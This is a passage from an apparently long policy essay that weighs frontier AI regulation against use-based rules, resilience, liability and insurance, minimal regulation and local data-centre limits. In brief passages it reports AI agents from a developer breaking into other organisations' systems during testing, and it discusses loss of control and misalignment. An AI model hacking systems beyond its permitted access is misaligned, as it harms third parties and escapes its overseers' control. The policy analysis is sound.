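Tractability has changed, however. A good draft bill was worth little in 2023 because Congress wouldn't have passed it. If lawmakers are now ten times as likely to use one, that cancels out the effect of the field becoming more crowded. Nobody has measured either effect, but this is why a crowded field can still be a good one to join during a brief political opening.

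Attention also doesn't guarantee legislation. As of August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), which covers selected bills, listed one enacted federal AI law, on intimate deepfakes. Many voters angry about data centres may be thinking of electricity bills and noise. Congress hasn't agreed on who should handle AI. Some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their jurisdiction, and Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over a rival who supported a joint committee like the one Marsh proposed.

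The best opportunities are therefore now in implementation. Another open letter asking Congress to regulate AI would add little, but there are still few people who can write a workable definition, staff a new office or judge a safety test. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* argues that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than ideas. It gives the example of opioids, where Congress passed major laws in 2016 and 2018 that dealt mainly with prescriptions. Deaths kept rising until 2022 because illegal fentanyl had become the larger threat. A frontier law tied to one compute threshold could fail in the same way, and might even do harm by leading people to think the risk is under control.

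Verification is another gap. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* lists it alongside transparency and resilience, and on-chip metering still has no working prototype. Competent auditors are also scarce, and the December 31 deadline will worsen the shortage. Todd considers the use of AI to concentrate power a more neglected problem, with only tens of people working on it directly. That work would be a useful check on the rest of the programme, because the ability to locate every chip and block any model also gives a government a great deal of power.

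Advocates should be modest about how much any of this achieves. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* reports several experts' warning that much governance research may prove useless, and adds that it's usually hard to tell whether a policy was good even after it takes effect. Independent checks on new laws would help with this, and few people are working on them.

Neglectedness should matter much less to a legislator than to a donor or someone choosing a career. A donor wants to know what one more dollar will add to everyone else's efforts, while a senator deciding how to vote wants to know whether the law would do more good than harm. That answer is the same even if 80 colleagues already agree. Legislators also have limited time, though, so they still have to compare a frontier AI bill with the other AI laws they could pass.

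## What critics would put first instead

A senator with time for only one AI bill next year could protect job applicants from biased software, pay hospitals to secure their computers, make developers pay for the damage their models do, or mostly leave the industry alone. Each option has supporters who would put it ahead of frontier regulation and compute governance.

### Rules on uses and present harms

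Critics would start with rules for the employers, police forces and platforms involved in harms that AI is already causing. The Institute for Law & AI gives examples. American police had run nearly a million facial-recognition searches by 2023 with software from Clearview AI, a company that copied billions of photographs from the internet. Judges across the country have used a program called COMPAS to assess defendants' risk when sentencing them. Several lawsuits allege that chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides.

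The victims are identifiable, and regulators can start from existing discrimination and privacy law. A compute threshold would miss most of these systems because they are small. Gupta and Reddie add that people in Africa, Southeast Asia and Latin America already live with imported surveillance tools, while institutions in richer countries define AI safety around frontier models.

State legislators seem to agree with the critics about where to start. Of the almost 150 AI laws they enacted in 2025, the institute names only two, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, as dealing with catastrophic risk from frontier developers. If those were the only ones, they made up little more than 1% of the total. Over half the states have restricted deceptive AI campaign material or required disclaimers on it, and nearly all prohibit sexual deepfakes made without consent. Counting laws is a crude measure of attention,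 since one difficult bill can take more time than ten easy ones.

Rules on uses are also harder to write than they look. Researchers have proposed at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of which conflict. Suppose a program predicts reoffending in two groups of 1,000 people. In group A 500 people will reoffend, and in group B 200 will. In both groups the program identifies 80% of future reoffenders, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend. It is equally accurate for both groups by those two measures, but it wrongly flags 100 of the 500 people in group A who would not reoffend (20%) and only 40 of the 800 in group B (5%). A legislature that wants the program to treat the groups equally has to decide which of these rates should be equal.

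In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warn against broad categories that treat all AI in hiring or insurance as "high-risk", because each field uses AI both to make life-changing decisions and to read scanned forms.

Advocates of frontier regulation reply that rules on uses come too late for some dangers. Hacking was already a crime when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the agents were still in testing. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies instead of models, lists jobs that only a frontier developer can lead, such as making a model resist manipulation and giving the government access before release. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), he accepts some use-based rules but argues that even well-designed ones are insufficient. That seems right for theft and loss of control, though frontier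 regulation doesn't help someone rejected by a badly designed hiring program.

### Does talk of catastrophe divert attention?

Some critics go further and say that warnings about extinction draw attention away from people AI is harming now. A 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

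Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

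The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first study they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause those harms by 0.18 points. Participants generally considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

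One result does suggest that existential headlines distract people from immediate harms. In the second study, people who read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of hypotheses (P = 0.051). The larger third study found a change of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance.

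The experiments are good evidence against the claim that reading about extinction makes ordinary people stop caring about bias or job losses. But reading five headlines once is very different from years of lobbying, and the more serious charge is about ministers, foundations and universities. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and says the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

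Even that version of the charge needs proof of cause and effect. Critics sometimes argue that talk of extinction advertises AI's power and so attracts investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then made people worry. The paper also asks why more investment would necessarily mean less work on present harms. Settling this would require comparing budgets and staff over time, but the count of state laws gives little sign of such a diversion in American legislatures.

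### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists who expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They would centre AI policy on resilience, with governments preparing society to withstand and recover from attacks and accidents, whichever model is involved.

Their main example is computer security. For years anyone has been able to download "fuzzers", programs that bombard software with unusual inputs until something breaks. Fuzzers find far more flaws than a person could, yet governments didn't restrict them. Defenders used them too, and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. In a follow-up essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor propose paying for AI-assisted security tests at schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewarding experts who report flaws. They admit that earlier transitions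 were rough, with 15-year-olds taking down major shopping sites.

A biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill as well as instructions. Governments can therefore screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials, and ask trusted experts to try to get past the checks. These measures also work against attackers who don't use AI. The US AI Action Plan already tells federally funded researchers to buy from DNA suppliers with robust screening, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026).

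Narayanan and Kapoor object to relying on restricted access because it can fail all at once. If somebody leaks a model's weights, or a better algorithm makes training cheap, a society that has counted on keeping the technology scarce would have few other defences. Restrictions also leave more applications dependent on fewer models. In the 2000s, computer worms spread widely partly because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in a dominant AI model could cause similar trouble. They consider chip export controls a modest intervention, but think they delay wide access to dangerous capabilities by a few months at most.

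Resilience is the better answer to capabilities that are already public, since a licence can't affect a model that people have already downloaded. Resilience does less about loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals on a vast scale, a speculative risk, partly because organisations try a system in less important work first and would shut it down if it misbehaved. This summer's incidents only partly fit that account, because the companies didn't stop their agents until after the attacks on other organisations.

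The evidence that resilience works against AI is also thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls current efforts "uneven and largely untested". DNA screening, for instance, could fail if an attacker found one supplier that doesn't screen.

Advocates of frontier rules mostly support stronger defences and say that rules can give defenders time to build them. Suppose a group of hospitals fixes 30% of its remaining software flaws each month, and attackers get a powerful new model three months after defenders do. About 34% of the flaws will still be there when the attackers get it (0.7³). A six-month delay would leave 12% (0.7⁶), while keeping the three-month delay and doubling the monthly repair rate to 60% would leave 6% (0.4³). In this example, faster repair helps more than a longer delay, but doing both would leave only 0.4% (0.4⁶).

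Resilience also makes emergency powers more usable. If hospitals and power companies depend on an AI model, ordering its developer to shut it down could itself kill people. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) therefore recommends that society prepare for the loss of critical infrastructure during a shutdown. The paper calls resilience "highly tractable" compared with slowing AI down. Narayanan and Kapoor give reasons to doubt that. They describe the US government's record as underwhelming, and resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, which makes it much harder than issuing an executive order against one company.

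### Liability and insurance

A legislature could also let developers decide what precautions to take and make them pay for the harm they cause. This appeals to people who think regulators know too little to set safety standards in advance. Crowell & Moring describe two federal bills of this kind, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, which would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue the agents' operators and developers.

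Liability works best for moderate harms that a company can afford to pay for. If an agent does $20 million of damage to an identifiable business, the business can sue and the developer can pay. The victim gets compensation, which a fine paid to the government wouldn't provide.

For a catastrophe, liability runs into the same limit as fines, since a company can't lose more than it has. A company that cares only about its own money will buy a precaution if

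c < (p₀ − p₁) × min(H, A)

where c is the precaution's cost, p₀ and p₁ are the chances of a catastrophe without and with it, H is the harm and A is the most the company can pay.

Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, and a $2 billion precaution cuts its probability from 1% to 0.2%. The precaution prevents expected harm of 0.008 × $1 trillion = $8 billion, so it is well worth buying. But a company with $50 billion to lose saves only 0.008 × $50 billion = $400 million in expected payments, so it won't buy the precaution. A start-up with $1 billion would save just $8 million.

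Compulsory insurance can help. If the law made the first company insure itself for $300 billion, and the insurer lowered the premium to match the lower risk, the precaution would save the company 0.008 × $300 billion = $2.4 billion in premiums, which is more than the precaution costs. With cover below $250 billion, the savings would be less than the cost.

Courts could also award extra damages for smaller accidents that might have become catastrophes. If the same precaution reduced the chance of such an accident from 10% to 2%, an additional $25 billion award would raise the precaution's expected value to the company by $2 billion. The company could afford to pay that award. But a judge or jury would have to decide how close the accident had come to a catastrophe, which would be hard to prove.

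Even with insurance, someone still has to decide what is safe. To set a premium, an insurer has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and it has no past catastrophes to learn from. If it charges every developer the same premium, a careful company saves nothing. Insurers would probably want tests, incident reports and audits, much as a frontier regulator would.

Victims would also have to show who caused the harm. If a criminal modifies an open-weight model and runs it through another company's software, the criminal, the model's developer and the software company may all have contributed. The Institute for Law & AI points out that lawsuits work especially poorly for people who can't afford a lawyer and for large groups in which each person loses only a little.

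Ball proposes combining liability with regulation. The government would license several private bodies to certify developers, and any developer that chose to join and met a body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. The bodies could compete and try different methods. This protection matters to developers only if they fear lawsuits, so clearer liability would make the scheme more attractive. But a certified company would have less to lose from misuse that its certifier didn't anticipate. Advocates of mandatory rules would also worry that the most reckless developer might not join.

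### As little new regulation as possible

President Trump sees AI as critical to global competition and the American stock market, and has resisted anything that might hold it back, the Associated Press reports. Still, his administration's March framework called on Congress to pass laws with aims unrelated to catastrophic risk: protecting children, preventing a surge in electricity costs, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship and teaching people to use AI.

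Critics who favor restraint start with the benefits that early rules can prevent. Narayanan and Kapoor, who support some regulation, recall that the US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed giving itself a way into private communications, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking. Officials were worried about real criminals, but they couldn't see most of the benefits they were putting at risk.

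Another objection concerns legitimacy. Narayanan and Kapoor think a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Estimates of catastrophic risk are an obvious example, because nobody can check them against past cases. The objection is stronger against a licence or a ban than against a duty to report incidents, which restricts very little.

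Critics also worry about competition with China. If Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, a 60-day review before each American release could use up more than a quarter of the American lead in models available to customers. The loss in actual capability would be smaller, because the developer could keep training and using its models during the review. A publication requirement like California's needn't delay a release.

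Minimal regulation best protects benefits that nobody has thought of yet, and it spares small companies the cost of compliance. But when an AI product harms people who never bought one, they must bear the harm themselves unless existing law already protects them.

Advocates also reply that officials can intervene even without rules, as they did in June with the export order against Anthropic. A statute with deadlines and court review might have interfered less with business. Rules can also encourage people to use a technology. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of small drones in the United States, where registrations rose rapidly after the aviation regulator set clear rules in 2016.

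Public opinion may not allow restraint to last. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Writers from the Institute for Progress fear, in a piece for Noahpinion, that a backlash could produce badly reasoned laws such as broad bans on new data centres. Some local bans have already begun.

### The data-centre votes

On November 3, voters in ten states considered 41 local measures on data centres and favoured new limits or requirements in 40, according to the National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of under 1,000 people. Other trackers counted up to 47 measures. Voters in Urbana and Hubbard, Ohio, approved outright bans with more than 75% of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms*. The industry and its allies had outspent local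 campaigns by about 100 to 1, according to the group Data Center Resistance, cited in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026).

These were mostly small places. Slade, Stockton and colleagues, in *The midterms’ biggest loser is a political lesson*, count 265,967 votes in all, or about 5,700 per measure. But polls suggest opposition is widespread. In Ohio, 55% of adults oppose building data centres in their communities, and concern about electricity bills and the grid is much the same in cities, suburbs and farming areas, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). Trump has said that communities that reject data centres will end up "backwards and poor".

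Voters were limiting compute, but their reasons had little to do with dangerous models. They objected to electricity costs, water use, noise and the loss of farmland. The most common measure capped a site's electrical demand, typically at 25 megawatts. That is enough to power about 20,000 H100s. Running at 40% of capacity, they could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five months. A site under the cap could therefore train a model that California counts as frontier, while the cap would block a much larger site used only to answer customers' questions.

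Local opposition can still slow the industry. WIRED's *New report indicates a growing public resistance to data centers* (2025) reports that Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, found that opponents had blocked or delayed $98 billion of projects between March and June 2025, compared with $64 billion over roughly the previous ten months. Construction was also growing rapidly, so part of the increase may reflect more projects to oppose.

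Restricting new data centers is a poor substitute for compute governance. State laws often protect sites that already have approval, and according to the National Law Review, existing capacity will become more valuable as new sites get harder to build. Companies with the largest clusters could therefore gain an advantage over newcomers. Developers may also move to other towns or countries, or spread their work over more sites, which would give a regulator more places to monitor.

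The limit could also disappear without AI becoming safer. Crowell & Moring report that on November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would change federal permitting and direct energy regulators to protect households from data centres' costs. If the bill becomes law and works, many voters will have less reason to object to the next data centre, whatever its owner plans to train there.

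### What competes and what combines

Public money is a limited source of conflict, because developers bear most of the costs of frontier rules. An Institute for Progress proposal would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests models, at least $84 million a year. If securing one hospital or school system cost $100,000, that budget would cover 840 of them. Cancelling the tests would free far less money than a national resilience programme would need.

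The shortage of skilled people is more serious. Someone who can judge whether a model could break into a power company's network can also help the company defend itself. Regulators, auditors, insurers and AI companies would all want to hire that person, and the AI companies can usually pay more. Starting every programme at once could leave each with staff who can't do the job. Governments could reduce the problem by sharing test results, so that when evaluators find a flaw, the people who have to fix it are told.

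Political attention is limited too. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep advanced models from bad actors may divert money and political effort from improving cyber security. That could happen if officials treated a restricted release as a solution, but it isn't inevitable, because people who work on frontier AI policy also back cyber defence. For example, IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* calls for public funding to find flaws in open-source software.

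One bill can also address both present harms and frontier safety. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told the Associated Press that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the White House framework, which includes child protection and electricity costs. A package could attract votes that a frontier bill alone wouldn't get. But each group could also lose something in negotiations. The obvious danger is pre-emption, because Congress could win industry support for federal safety rules by cancelling state protections against discrimination.

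Liability combines well with incident reports and audits, which would give victims evidence and insurers a basis for setting premiums. It conflicts with rules that give immunity to companies that comply. Supporters of minimal regulation could accept grants for cyber defence or research on chip verification, but they want to avoid licences and bans.

Narayanan and Kapoor support transparency requirements, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and more technical expertise in government, because these help whether or not AI turns out to be a normal technology. Much of SB 53 consists of such measures. They disagree with advocates of frontier regulation mainly about licences and limits on open-weight models.

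The two programmes can't be fully combined on open-weight models. Narayanan and Kapoor would encourage the release of such models to increase competition and give defenders better tools, although they concede that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend proceeding cautiously and being ready to change course, but a government that changed course could restrict only future releases.
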